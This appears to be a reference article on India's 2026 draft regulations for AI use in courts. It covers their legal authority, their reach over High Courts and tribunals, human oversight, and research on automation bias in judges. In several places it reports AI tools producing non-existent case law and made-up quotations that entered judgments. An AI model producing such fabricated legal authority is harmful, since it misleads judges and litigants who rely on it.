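# India's draft rules on the use of artificial intelligence in courts (2026)

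## What the draft is and how Indian courts already use AI

The *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* are draft rules by the Supreme Court of India. They are the Court's first attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) throughout the judiciary, from the Supreme Court to local trial courts and tribunals. The Court's five-judge Artificial Intelligence Committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and invited public comments. The Draft Regulations would allow courts to use AI to help with work such as translation, transcription, scheduling and legal research. They would prohibit a short list of uses and leave the final decision in every case to a human judge.

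### Publication and consultation

On 5 December 2025 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that AI tools were still in a controlled pilot phase and that no formal policy or guidelines existed for AI in judicial work. According to Lokmat Times, he listed the difficulties the judiciary was aware of: biased algorithms, faulty translation, data privacy and security, and the need for people to check AI output by hand.

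Five days later, Chief Justice of India Surya Kant reconstituted the committee that later wrote the draft, with Justice P.S. Narasimha of the Supreme Court as chair. The Week's *CJI Surya Kant reconstitutes AI committee of SC* (2025) lists four other members, all from the High Courts: Sanjeev Sachdeva, Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, and Justices Raja Vijayaraghavan V. of Kerala, Anoop Chitkara of Punjab and Haryana, and Suraj Govindaraj of Karnataka. The Wire (2026) named the same five members when the draft appeared. LiveLaw's *CJI Surya Kant Reconstitutes Supreme Court's Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2025) adds two officials: Anupam Patra, the Court's registrar for technology, as secretary, and Ashish J. Shiradhonkar of the Court's e-Committee as a special invitee. Neither list includes a practising lawyer or an outside scholar. The June notice mentions "due deliberations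 and consultation" before publication but does not name anyone the committee consulted.

The Court tasked this committee with guiding the adoption of AI tools, for the sake of efficiency, access and transparency, and with overseeing them. The draft reflects both tasks. Regulation 4 makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority", while regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and regulation 17 is titled "Innovation over Restraint". Complaints from the Supreme Court and several High Courts about AI tools that produced non-existent case law were a more immediate reason to write rules. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) noted that some of this case law had influenced judgments.

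The public first had until 20 June, or 17 days, to comment on a draft that would reach every court in the country. Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, reported the draft's publication the evening it came out. On 16 June the committee issued a second notice, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which moved the deadline to 15 July because of the response so far and requests from stakeholders for more time. The consultation therefore ran for six weeks. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), the body of lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, was among those who responded. It urged caution in bringing AI into the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*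 (2026).

As of early December 2026 the text is still a draft. It would take effect at the Supreme Court only on a date that the Chief Justice of India sets by notification, and no notification or revised text has come to light. Business Standard's *Balance AI-driven judicial transformation with constitutional values* (2026) reports that in early October Chief Justice Surya Kant called on courts to embrace AI and digital tools while protecting dignity, equality, liberty and fairness. Some press coverage from November 2026 describes the June draft as if the Court had just released its rules, including a report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) on how AI is changing Indian courts.

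### The courts and their backlog

India has a single hierarchy of courts whose judges apply both national and state law, unlike the United States, which has separate federal and state courts. The Supreme Court, at the top, hears appeals from the rest of the system, disputes between governments, and petitions from people who allege a breach of their fundamental rights. Its rulings on the law bind every other court. Two or three judges hear most of its cases, but a substantial question about the meaning of the Constitution requires a Constitution Bench of at least five.

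The 25 High Courts are below it, each responsible for one or more states or territories. They hear appeals, review the acts of government and supervise the lower courts, which Indians usually call the district judiciary. These lower courts handle most cases. Civil suits and criminal prosecutions normally begin there, with witnesses testifying and judges deciding most questions of fact. A judge in a district court may work alone in a crowded courtroom, with one stenographer and a long list of cases for the day.

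Tribunals are partly outside this hierarchy of courts. Parliament created them to decide disputes in particular fields, such as tax, company law or the environment, and statutory commissions do similar work for consumer complaints. The committee counts all these bodies as a "Court" when they decide disputes, so an AI tool in a consumer commission would fall under the same regulations as one in the Supreme Court.

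Indian courts also differ in the language they use. The Supreme Court and, for the most part, the High Courts work in English, but district court trials are often held in the language of the state. A litigant in rural Gujarat or Assam may therefore be unable to read the judgment that decides their case. To address this, Indian courts began using machine translation well before chatbots became common.

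The other pressure is delay. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal directories, reports over 93,000 pending matters in March 2026. It does not name the court, but the figure probably covers the Supreme Court alone, since the High Courts have millions of pending cases and the district courts have tens of millions. Chambers and Partners suggests that AI could reduce backlogs by preparing the daily lists of cases, transcribing hearings, helping with research and checking new filings for defects. These uses save clerical or preparatory time, but they do not add judges or speed up a trial that has stalled because a witness failed to appear. The gains are therefore likely to be real but uneven, and they depend a good deal on whether the tools reach the district courts, where most of the cases are.

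### Tools already in use

Computers came into Indian courts mainly through eCourts, a national programme. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) divides it into three phases, the first of which ran from 2007 to 2015 and laid the foundations. The third phase budgets 53.57 crore rupees (about 536 million) for future technology, including AI, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026).

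SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software ("legal translation software"), translates judgments. Sources differ slightly on how many languages it covers, with Jagran reporting more than 15. In July 2025 the government told parliament that the Supreme Court was using AI to translate judgments from English into 18 Indian languages, including Assamese, Bengali and Garo (reply reproduced in Chhattisgarh Top News, 2025). The law school NLU Jodhpur's 2026 commentary on the draft gives 19 languages, with translation in both directions. The number of languages is a weak measure of success because it doesn't show how many judgments the software has translated into each one or, more important for a litigant relying on the Garo version, how many of those translations a competent person has checked against the original.

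SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, has a more ambitious purpose, which is to help judges understand case files and find the relevant law. According to NLU Jodhpur, the Court launched it on 6 April 2021, and Jagran still described it as experimental in November 2026. The long trial, about five and a half years, suggests that research support judges would trust is harder to provide than translation, or at least that the Court has been slower to adopt it for daily work.

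A newer research tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), comes from the National Informatics Centre, the central government's information technology agency. Meghwal told the Lok Sabha on 31 July 2026 that it was in pilot testing. Judges can dictate orders and judgments with another of the agency's tools, Digital Courts 2.1, and IANS lists voice-to-text transcription and translation among its features. Dictation software leaves the reasoning to the judge, who speaks the words and can read them back, whereas a research assistant selects which precedents the judge sees on the screen.

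Kerala's courts have gone furthest in using AI for transcription. The High Court there adopted its own AI policy in 2025 and has made Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, mandatory for recording witness statements throughout the state, according to Jagran. This is hard to reconcile with the minister's description of controlled pilots, unless his answer covered only the central eCourts project. High Courts largely run their own affairs, so Kerala's could act without waiting for national rules.

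The Supreme Court also uses AI to transcribe oral argument before Constitution Benches, and it publishes the transcripts on its website. If the software gets a lawyer's words wrong, the lawyer's written submissions are on file and five or more judges heard the argument. A witness statement has no such backup. The transcript becomes the record of what the witness said, and an appeal court that never saw the witness will rely on it years later, so a dropped "not" could change the result. Mistakes by the tool with the widest compulsory use can therefore do serious harm, and much depends on whether somebody reads the transcript while the witness is still in the room.

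Two other uses concern the public's dealings with the court office. Su Sahayak is an assistant for visitors to the Supreme Court's website. The other use is defect checking. Court staff check each new filing for formal defects, such as a missing document or an unpaid fee, which the lawyer must fix before the case can be listed before a judge. Software can flag these defects immediately. A false alarm will normally delay the case by a few days, which matters more to a person in custody seeking bail than to the parties in a boundary dispute.

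All of these tools are older than the rules that would govern them. Regulation 41 would give the proposed AI Secretariats, the staff offices that support the court AI committees, one year from when the rules take effect to review every system already in use. It would not require courts to switch off a tool awaiting review.

### Generative AI, language models and hallucination

Regulation 3 of the Draft Regulations defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that learns from data and produces decisions, predictions or recommendations with varying degrees of autonomy. An "AI System" is any software, device or process that uses AI for a task connected with a court's work, including filing, scheduling, research, drafting, translation and transcription. This definition covers every tool described above.

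The definition excludes general-purpose software unless it has AI embedded in it or depends on AI to function. This distinction would have been clear a few years ago, but ordinary word processors, search engines and email programs now come with AI features, many of them on by default. A clerk who accepts a suggested sentence may be using an AI System without having thought about it. The exception will probably shrink further as software updates add more AI features.

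Most current AI uses *machine learning*, in which a system finds patterns in many examples and applies them to new material, rather than following rules a programmer wrote for each task. For example, a speech recognition program trained on enough recordings paired with correct transcripts can turn unfamiliar speech into text.

Under regulation 3(1)(y), *generative AI* covers systems that use statistical patterns in large amounts of existing data to produce new text, images, audio, video or computer code. A *large language model* is the kind that works with text. The committee describes it as a system trained on extensive text that can understand, generate and transform language, and gives translation, summaries and help with legal research as examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Broadly, a model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation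 of the text so far at each step. Further training makes the answers more useful and accurate, and many products let the model consult a database or the web before it replies, but it still works by producing probable text.

This causes *hallucination*, which is output that looks plausible but is false, invented or without support in any source. Legal citations are prone to it because they have a fixed form, with the names of two parties, a year, a series of law reports and a page number. A model that has processed thousands of citations can produce a correctly formatted one for a case that no court ever heard, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone that it is invented. Connecting the model to a real legal database makes hallucination less likely but does not rule it out, since the model may still describe a genuine judgment wrongly.

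The committee's definition, in regulation 3(1)(z), also covers such errors, because it includes misleading output and misstatements of facts, evidence, statutes or legal principles. It would therefore cover citing a real precedent for something it did not decide and, on a natural reading, a translation that turned a conditional order into a final one. This is wider than the popular sense of the term, which mostly suggests invented cases. It is also more useful for a court, because a lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but somebody has to read the judgment to discover that a real case has been misdescribed.

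The limits of generative AI are less clear. It is uncertain whether a machine transcript of a witness's words counts as "new content", since the program produces the text but the witness supplied the words. An engineer might or might not class a transcription program as generative AI, depending on how it works. This matters because the committee included a rule in the definition that nobody may file generative AI content in a court without disclosing its origin and having it verified.

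### How the draft is laid out

The draft has 57 regulations in ten chapters. Chapters IV and V, on institutions and oversight, contain 24 of them, and the chapter on what courts may and may not do with AI contains four.

| Chapter | Regulations | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–3 | Start dates, application, definitions |
| II | 4–17 | General principles, including human primacy (4), accountability and verification (8) and the presumption in favour of adoption (16) |
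| III | 18–21 | Permitted uses (19), prohibited uses (20), action after a violation (21) |
| IV | 22–34 | The proposed national Apex Body, the AI Committees of the courts and their Secretariats |
| V | 35–45 | Impact assessments, testing, audits, incident records, disclosure (43), verification of AI-generated content (44) |
| VI | 46 | Private suppliers |
| VII | 47–48 | Data protection and sensitive judicial data |
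| VIII | 49–51 | Training and best practice |
| IX | 52–53 | Complaints and other remedies |
| X | 54–57 | Relation to other laws, power to relax the rules, periodic review |

The chapter titles do not always show where a rule is. Most of the guidance on what a lawyer should disclose about a pleading written with AI is in regulation 43, in a chapter on audits and incidents, and the rest is in the definition of generative AI. The duty to check AI output before using it and two exceptions to that duty are in regulation 8, among the general principles.

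The committee called its text a preliminary draft, and parts of it are unfinished. Regulation 46 requires special documentation for "High-Risk AI Tools", a term that regulation 3 does not define. In regulation 37, the second paragraph is numbered but the first is not. Regulation 43 requires parties to declare their use of AI in the format of Annexure I, and courts to declare theirs in the format of Annexure II, but the copy of the Draft Regulations on the Allahabad High Court's website includes neither annexure. This gap matters more in practice, because lawyers who worked from that copy had to comment on a certificate they would sign under the rules without seeing its wording.

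## Whom the rules would bind, and by what authority

The Draft Regulations would come into force court by court. Under regulation 1(2), the Chief Justice of India would set the start date for the Supreme Court by a notification in the Official Gazette, the government's journal of new laws and orders. The Chief Justice of each High Court would do the same for that court and for the district courts, tribunals and statutory commissions within its jurisdiction. Different provisions could start on different dates, so a High Court could begin with the list of prohibited uses and postpone the duties of lawyers. No Chief Justice would have a deadline. In *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, Singla (2026) sees possible friction here because each of the 25 High Courts runs its own administration.

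Regulation 2 applies the rules to AI used in any "judicial, adjudicatory or administrative function" of a court. That covers a judge who uses AI to summarise a file and a clerk who uses it to prepare the daily list. A lawyer drafting a petition performs no function of the court, but regulation 43 would still require the lawyer to declare the use of AI when filing the petition. Regulation 46 would also affect private suppliers by setting terms for their contracts. A court can direct its own clerks by internal instruction, but it needs firmer legal authority to impose duties on lawyers and litigants.

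### Rules, directions or a model

The committee did not say what legal power the regulations would be made under, in the draft or in the notice the Supreme Court of India published with it. The draft could be any of three things.

The draft could be a set of binding procedural rules. Article 145(1) of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval and subject to any law that Parliament passes. The Supreme Court Rules, 2013 were made under this power and bind everyone who files a case there. An advocate's opinion article, The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026), argues that the draft's enforceability is "legally suspect" because, unlike the 2013 Rules, it does not cite its constitutional authority. Regulation 1(2) of the draft also does not provide for the President's approval.

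Administrative directions are quicker, because a Chief Justice also runs the court's administration and can tell the people who work there which tools to use. In April 2026, the Punjab and Haryana High Court issued a circular barring its judicial officers from using AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, for legal research or for writing judgments. The circular needed nobody else's approval, but it governs only judges and staff under that court's control.

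Model standards bind nobody until a court adopts them under its own powers. The Supreme Court's e-Committee, which oversees the computerisation of the courts, has already published model rules for live-streaming and recording hearings.

The draft's legal status is unclear. Its publication in the Gazette and constant use of "shall" suggest binding rules. However, Regulation 54 ranks the Draft Regulations below the obligations that judges and courts have under "the rules of Court", which suggests that the regulations are not themselves rules of court. Regulation 26(3) provides for a sub-committee to frame and recommend procedural rules on AI, so the committee seems to expect such rules to come later. The draft reads most naturally as an administrative scheme for the courts' own use of AI that also includes some procedural duties for lawyers. Those duties have the weakest legal basis, because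 an administrative scheme does not ordinarily bind people outside the institution.

The Supreme Court declined a fourth route, which was to issue guidelines in a judgment. Unlike a document from one of the Court's committees, a judgment would have bound the High Courts. Article 142 allows the Court to make any order necessary to do "complete justice" in a case before it, and the Court has sometimes issued general guidelines in a judgment to fill a gap in the law. In 1997, for example, it laid down rules on sexual harassment at work that applied until Parliament legislated in 2013. Kartikeya Rawal petitioned the Court against the "unregulated" use of AI in the judicial system, but on 5 December 2025 it refused to hear the petition. According to The Week's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary* (2025), the judges were aware of the problem but preferred to deal with it on the administrative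 side.

### The High Courts' independence

SCAORA put the constitutional objection directly to Justice Narasimha, the committee's chair, in July. As LiveLaw reports it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The draft does not specify whether it rests on Article 145, on Article 142 or on neither, as a set of model standards.
2. Article 145 lets the Supreme Court regulate its own practice and procedure.
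3. The High Courts have independent powers to make their own rules.
4. The Supreme Court therefore cannot use Article 145 to impose binding regulations on them.

The constitutional points are well accepted. The Supreme Court can overturn a High Court's judgment, but it does not manage the High Courts. Article 225 preserves their power to make rules for their own proceedings. Article 227 gives each High Court superintendence over the courts and tribunals in its territory, and Article 235 gives it control of the district courts. Chief Justice Surya Kant has said that the Supreme Court is not a headmaster and must respect the High Courts' independent constitutional space. The advocate in The Week uses this remark to argue that the rules should cover only the Supreme Court.

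The obvious reply, which the committee has not made in public, is that the objection assumes the Supreme Court would impose the rules, while regulation 1(2) leaves that to each High Court. If the Chief Justice in Chennai or Kolkata chooses to notify them, they take effect under the High Court's own authority. Article 145 is then irrelevant, because the Supreme Court would only have supplied the text.

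That reply is more convincing about the start date than about what happens afterwards. Regulation 24 empowers the proposed Apex Body, a national authority at the Supreme Court, to set and periodically revise "minimum mandatory standards" for "compliance by all Courts". Regulation 33 requires every High Court to set up an AI Committee that works within those standards. The committee may add local directions consistent with the standards, but it can only recommend changes to the regulations themselves. A High Court would therefore choose when the rules start but have little say over what they require. If it notified the rules in 2027, the Apex Body could still rewrite the standards in 2029, and the draft has no procedure for leaving the scheme.

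Regulation 1(2) allows a High Court to bring in provisions separately, so it could notify the general principles and the prohibited uses but avoid supervision by leaving out regulations 24 and 33. Nothing in the wording prevents this, though the committee may not have intended it and NLU Jodhpur reads the draft as meant to bind every High Court.

Mishra, Narain and colleagues, from a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, warn in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that this freedom could lead to "selective and piecemeal enforcement". They also find no evident legal basis for a body within the Supreme Court to prescribe mandatory standards for all courts. These criticisms are in tension, because giving High Courts more freedom to pick provisions reduces what the Supreme Court imposes on them but makes the national scheme less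 uniform.

Mishra and colleagues propose splitting the draft rules in two. The Supreme Court would make binding rules for itself under Article 145 and publish a model framework, which the High Courts would adopt under Articles 225, 227 and 235 and the tribunals under their own rule-making powers. This is legally sounder and would give the lawyers' duties a proper basis. It would also be slow, because the President would have to approve the Supreme Court's rules, and a High Court making rules for its district courts under Article 227 needs the approval of the state's Governor. Regulation 1(2) requires only a Chief Justice's notification. Parliament could settle most of the matter with a statute, since the rule-making powers in Articles 145 and 225 are subject to legislation, but judges may not want politicians to decide how courts work.

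Justice Narasimha thanked SCAORA and promised extensive deliberation on its recommendations in the coming weeks. No public answer has followed on the source of the power to make the rules.

### Other laws and the power to relax the rules

If the Draft Regulations conflict with another law on the same subject, the other law prevails under regulation 54. The Draft Regulations override administrative instructions, but only where the regulations give a person more protection. Their effect on a High Court's existing AI policy therefore depends on the policy's legal form. Kerala issued its 2025 policy for the district courts as an official memorandum. If Kerala notified the Draft Regulations, they would override any weaker safeguard in that memorandum. If the High Court had instead put the policy into formal rules under Article 227, those rules would probably prevail.

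The draft's effect on the Punjab and Haryana circular is less clear. The circular bans chatbots, which is stricter than the draft, which permits legal research with approved tools. The draft therefore does not obviously offer anyone "a higher degree of protection", and the circular would survive regulation 54. But regulation 55 allows a Chief Justice to issue only directions that are consistent with the regulations, and regulation 16 requires written reasons for any restriction on AI and limits the restriction to what the concern demands. The High Court's main concerns are invented case law and the confidentiality of case files, and it would have to explain why approving one secure research tool and banning the rest would not address them.

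Regulation 56 also lets "the Chief Justice" relax or modify any provision for a specific court, AI System or set of circumstances, with written reasons. The draft does not define the term, but other regulations use it for the head of each High Court as well as the Chief Justice of India. On that reading, the national standards would bind High Courts fairly weakly, because a High Court's Chief Justice could relax even the duty to follow them and would only have to inform the Apex Body within two weeks afterwards.

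The power to relax the rules does not extend to the uses prohibited in regulation 20, and no relaxation may violate the general principles in Chapter II. Mishra and colleagues found what looks like a gap, because the ban on using AI to predict the outcome of a dispute is in regulation 16 and so lacks the express protection given to the prohibitions in regulation 20. The gap is narrower than they suggest, since regulation 16 is in Chapter II. A Chief Justice who wanted to allow outcome prediction would have to argue that the ban, as a proviso to a general principle, is not part of that principle. Moving the ban to regulation 20, as Mishra and colleagues recommend, would remove that argument.

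### A High Court that never adopts the rules

If the Bombay High Court notified all of the Draft Regulations and the Madras High Court never did, the district courts in Chennai would continue under whatever policy the Madras High Court chose. The Madras High Court would not have to create an AI Committee, because the regulation requiring one would not be in force there, and the one-year period for reviewing existing tools would never begin. The Apex Body's power over "all Courts" could not create a duty in Madras without a constitutional source of its own, because that power would have come into force through notifications made for other courts.

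The gap would affect appeals to the Supreme Court. A lawyer appealing a case from Chennai would have to declare any AI used in the new petition, but the trial record might include a transcript or translation that was produced by a tool not listed in any public register and that nobody had to certify.

The draft is even harder to apply to tribunals. The National Company Law Tribunal, which handles corporate insolvency among other things, has benches in Mumbai and Chennai. Regulation 33(4) places national tribunals under the Supreme Court's AI Committee and state-level ones under the High Court's. But Regulation 1(2) lets the Chief Justice of India bring the rules into force only for the Supreme Court, and leaves tribunals to the High Court in whose jurisdiction they fall. If the Bombay High Court had brought the rules into force and the Madras High Court had not, the Mumbai bench would have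 to follow them and the Chennai bench would not, although both belong to one tribunal and would answer to one AI Committee. One could argue that a national tribunal falls within no single High Court's jurisdiction, but then nobody could bring the rules into force for it.

No one would oversee a state consumer commission in Chennai under the scheme, since the Madras High Court would have no AI Committee. The commission would rely instead on the statute that created it. Mishra and colleagues note that tribunals and commissions take their procedure from such statutes and are generally under the government's administrative control, with the High Court supervising them under Article 227. Even where the rules did apply, regulation 54 would give the parent statute precedence. The committee could fix part of this by adding a clause to regulation 1(2) that names who brings the rules into force for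 national tribunals, but it would still need a power to bind them.

### The August 2026 order on government use of AI

The Supreme Court has been much less willing to write AI rules for the rest of the state. The advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami asked it for binding guidelines on high-risk AI in welfare, policing, surveillance and content moderation. He wanted an expert committee to draft the guidelines within three months, and he wanted the Court to give them the force of law under Articles 141 and 142 until Parliament legislated. At the hearing on 13 August 2026, he pressed a smaller request for an affidavit listing the high-risk systems that central ministries and agencies use or propose to use. According to the Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court asks Centre to consider plea flagging high-risk AI*, the list was to include each system's legal basis, vendor and audit status.

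The bench, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, disposed of the petition without expressing an opinion on its merits and left the government to consider the suggestions. "We are not the experts," the Chief Justice said, explaining that the issue was highly technical and a matter of policy (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

The more convincing explanation for the contrast with the courts' own rules is that judges administer the courts, while ministers answer to Parliament for welfare and policing. Lack of expertise cannot explain it, because AI in a registry is no less technical than AI in a welfare office. But the same institutional reasoning also supports giving authority over the rules to the High Courts, which administer themselves and the district courts below them.

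The Chief Justice told the petitioner that AI in the judicial system was already "well-regulated" and that the "very comprehensive" regulations were on the website. He was most likely referring to the June draft, which was not in force. Consultation on it had closed four weeks earlier.

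## Human oversight: what it means for a judge to remain the decision-maker

The central commitment of the Supreme Court of India's draft rules is that a judge will still decide every case, though the rules' eventual legal force is unsettled. The draft expresses this commitment through four terms that overlap but serve different purposes.

### Four overlapping terms

*Human primacy*, in regulation 4, is about authority. Only judicial officers may finally determine "matters of law, fact and justice", and an AI System may only assist them. The regulation prescribes no procedure, so a judge who signs an order has exercised the ultimate authority over it, whether the judge spent an hour on the file or a minute. Regulation 4(2) also forbids AI to "compromise the independent exercise of judicial authority", which matters because a judge with full authority can still be influenced by what the AI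 System shows them.

Regulation 3(1)(zb) defines *Human-in-the-Loop* as a procedure in which a human must review, supervise and verify the AI output, and must keep the final decision and the responsibility for it. The definition requires "a human", not specifically a judge, so a court officer who checks a translation would satisfy it. Regulation 12 lists this procedure among the "heightened safeguards" for uses that pose higher risks to personal liberty, legal rights or the integrity of outcomes. Independent oversight is another of these safeguards, but the regulation does not specify who would carry it out or what they would examine.

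Regulation 3(1)(j) defines *Algorithmic Decision-Making* more broadly than most people would. A court engages in it when an algorithm's output, or any part of it, settles a decision or helps to "inform" or "recommend" one. A judge who reads a machine summary of a file before deciding has therefore engaged in it, and so has a clerk who relies on software to calculate a court fee. The committee could not have banned algorithmic decision-making outright without banning most of the uses it wants to encourage.

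Regulation 20(1)(c) makes AI output on adjudicative or sentencing questions advisory only. The judge need not follow it and must subject it to "independent judicial evaluation". Regulation 40 also gives the officer who supervises an AI System full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output. The officer does not have to record which of these happened, or why, so nobody could later tell from the record whether a judge had considered disagreeing with the software.

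The draft's terms are not always consistent. Human-in-the-Loop makes verification mandatory, but a proviso to regulation 8(3) lets the responsible officer waive it by giving written reasons. In adjudication, the prohibition in regulation 20 should prevail because no authority may relax it. The position on summaries is less clear. A summary gives the judge facts but no view on the outcome, so an officer could argue that it is not output "in relation to adjudicative or sentencing questions" and waive verification.

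### What "alone" and "without" allow

Under regulation 20(1)(b), a court may not let Algorithmic Decision-Making "alone" produce a judgment, order or finding, and may not base one "solely" on material that an AI System generated. The definition of Algorithmic Decision-Making includes decisions that an algorithm merely informed, so the scope of the first ban depends almost entirely on the word "alone". It presumably means without human judgment, so a small amount of human judgment would be enough to comply.

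Regulation 20(1)(c) provides that no AI System shall perform adjudication or sentencing "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop". A ban worded this way normally implies that AI may perform both with a human in the loop, just as a rule against driving without a licence implies that people with a licence may drive. On that reading, software could decide road accident compensation claims in bulk, provided that a judge reviewed and approved each result. The Pioneer reported that regulation 20 strictly forbids the use of AI to reach judgments and sentences, as most readers would expect from a list of prohibited uses, but the actual wording is looser.

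The rest of the draft mostly supports the stricter view. Regulation 4 reserves the determination of law and fact to judges, and the proviso to regulation 16 rules out tools that replace humans in decision-making. Regulation 20(1)(c) itself goes on to limit the output to advice, and software that only gives advice is not adjudicating. But if AI may never adjudicate, the words "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop" have no purpose, and lawyers are reluctant to read a provision in a way that ignores some of its words.

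Regulation 20(1)(c) may be there to ensure that a human checks the work of programs that take part in an "adjudicatory function" without deciding anything. Regulation 3(1)(a) defines that term to include recording evidence and framing the issues for trial, as well as passing orders and sentences, so it covers a program that transcribes a witness's testimony. This reading is plausible for transcription, but it does not explain why the committee mentioned sentencing, which involves little preparatory work of that kind.

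A High Court that wanted to experiment with machine-written judgments could cite the current text in support. The committee could remove the doubt by dropping the condition, so that no AI System may adjudicate or sentence and any output on those questions is only advice.

### Whether a reviewing judge catches the errors

The draft contains no explicit argument for relying on human review, but its provisions imply one:

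1. A human reviews AI output before it affects a case.
2. A human who reviews the output can detect its errors and correct them.
3. The decision therefore remains the human's.

A judge who signs an order is legally responsible for it, whether or not reviewers are good at detecting errors. But regulation 4(2) protects the *independent* exercise of authority, which depends on whose judgment actually settled the case. Mishra and colleagues predict that Human-in-the-Loop will lead humans to accept AI output by default and serve mainly to legitimise it. They cite no studies in support, so their prediction should be checked against existing research.

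*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It resembles *anchoring*, in which a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just seen. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) showed that experienced legal professionals gave sentences closer to a suggested figure, even when they had produced that figure themselves by throwing dice. Experience did not reduce the effect. The paper's explanation is that a number brings to mind the arguments that support it. An AI draft also supplies the arguments, so its influence could be at least as strong, although these experiments involved no software.

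The best field evidence on machine advice comes from a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature. India's draft would ban such scores, but the trial is still relevant because it measured what happens when a judge with the final say receives a machine's advice.

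Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The effect is clearer in cases where the tool recommended cash bail. The judge imposed cash bail in 43% of these without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it.

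The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The tool on its own did worse than the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have committed a crime if released. The judge still moved somewhat towards its recommendations, which is consistent with mild automation bias, but went against about a quarter of them, which is far from rubber-stamping. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, found little overall effect, but some signs that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky.

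*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk-score studies overwhelmingly from the United States, also found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, frequent overrides and no evidence of over-reliance. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced sentencing less over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased their influence.

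This is good evidence against the claim that reviewers always accept whatever they see. But judges who reject advice can add errors as well as correct them. In the Virginia research, judges' departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate analysis of over 50,000 convictions in the state. It found markedly less jail time where judges relied on the scores, but also apparent discrimination against Black offenders. Another study in the review, of 62 judges, found that some improved on the algorithm by giving weight to aggravating facts the algorithm left out. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

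The Wisconsin result also may not generalise widely. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to advice as depending partly on the design of the experiment. The Wisconsin judge saw scores in some hearings and not in others. If the judge learned a pattern from the scores and applied it in the hearings without them, the trial would understate the scores' influence.

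A more serious limitation for India is that a risk score is very different from a summary or a draft order. A judge can compare a score with their own reading of the arrest papers, but a summary replaces that reading. A judge who checks the summary for sense may notice a contradiction, but will not notice if the software left out the fact that the accused had surrendered voluntarily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude document generation from their review, so their finding of no over-reliance does not extend to it.

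The closest evidence on language models comes from Pakistan, whose trial courts share India's common-law tradition and heavy caseloads. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot connected to a database of Pakistani judgments and statutes, and six lectures on using it in judicial work. The second group, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

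Districts with more judges in the targeted-training group resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had the tool and the training, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise. The researchers also had a language model compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the experiment, and they checked its ratings against those of two Pakistani lawyers. The later judgment was better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for judges without the tool. But the judges supplied these judgments as coursework and may have picked their better ones.

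The chat logs give more direct evidence of who is deciding. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated the substance by asking the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. The experiment did not measure how carefully judges checked the model's output. Appeals are a crude test, because a litigant has to spot the error and be able to afford a challenge. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but it may be several years before there are enough to study.

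American judges report much less delegation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of 112 federal judges, 4.5% (about five judges) reported using AI to inform decisions, 1.8% (about two) to make them, and 1.8% to draft documents such as orders and judgments, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). These are answers to a questionnaire, while the Pakistani figures come from what judges typed. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who were formally in the loop but issued rulings containing made-up quotations and misstated outcomes of earlier cases. They withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

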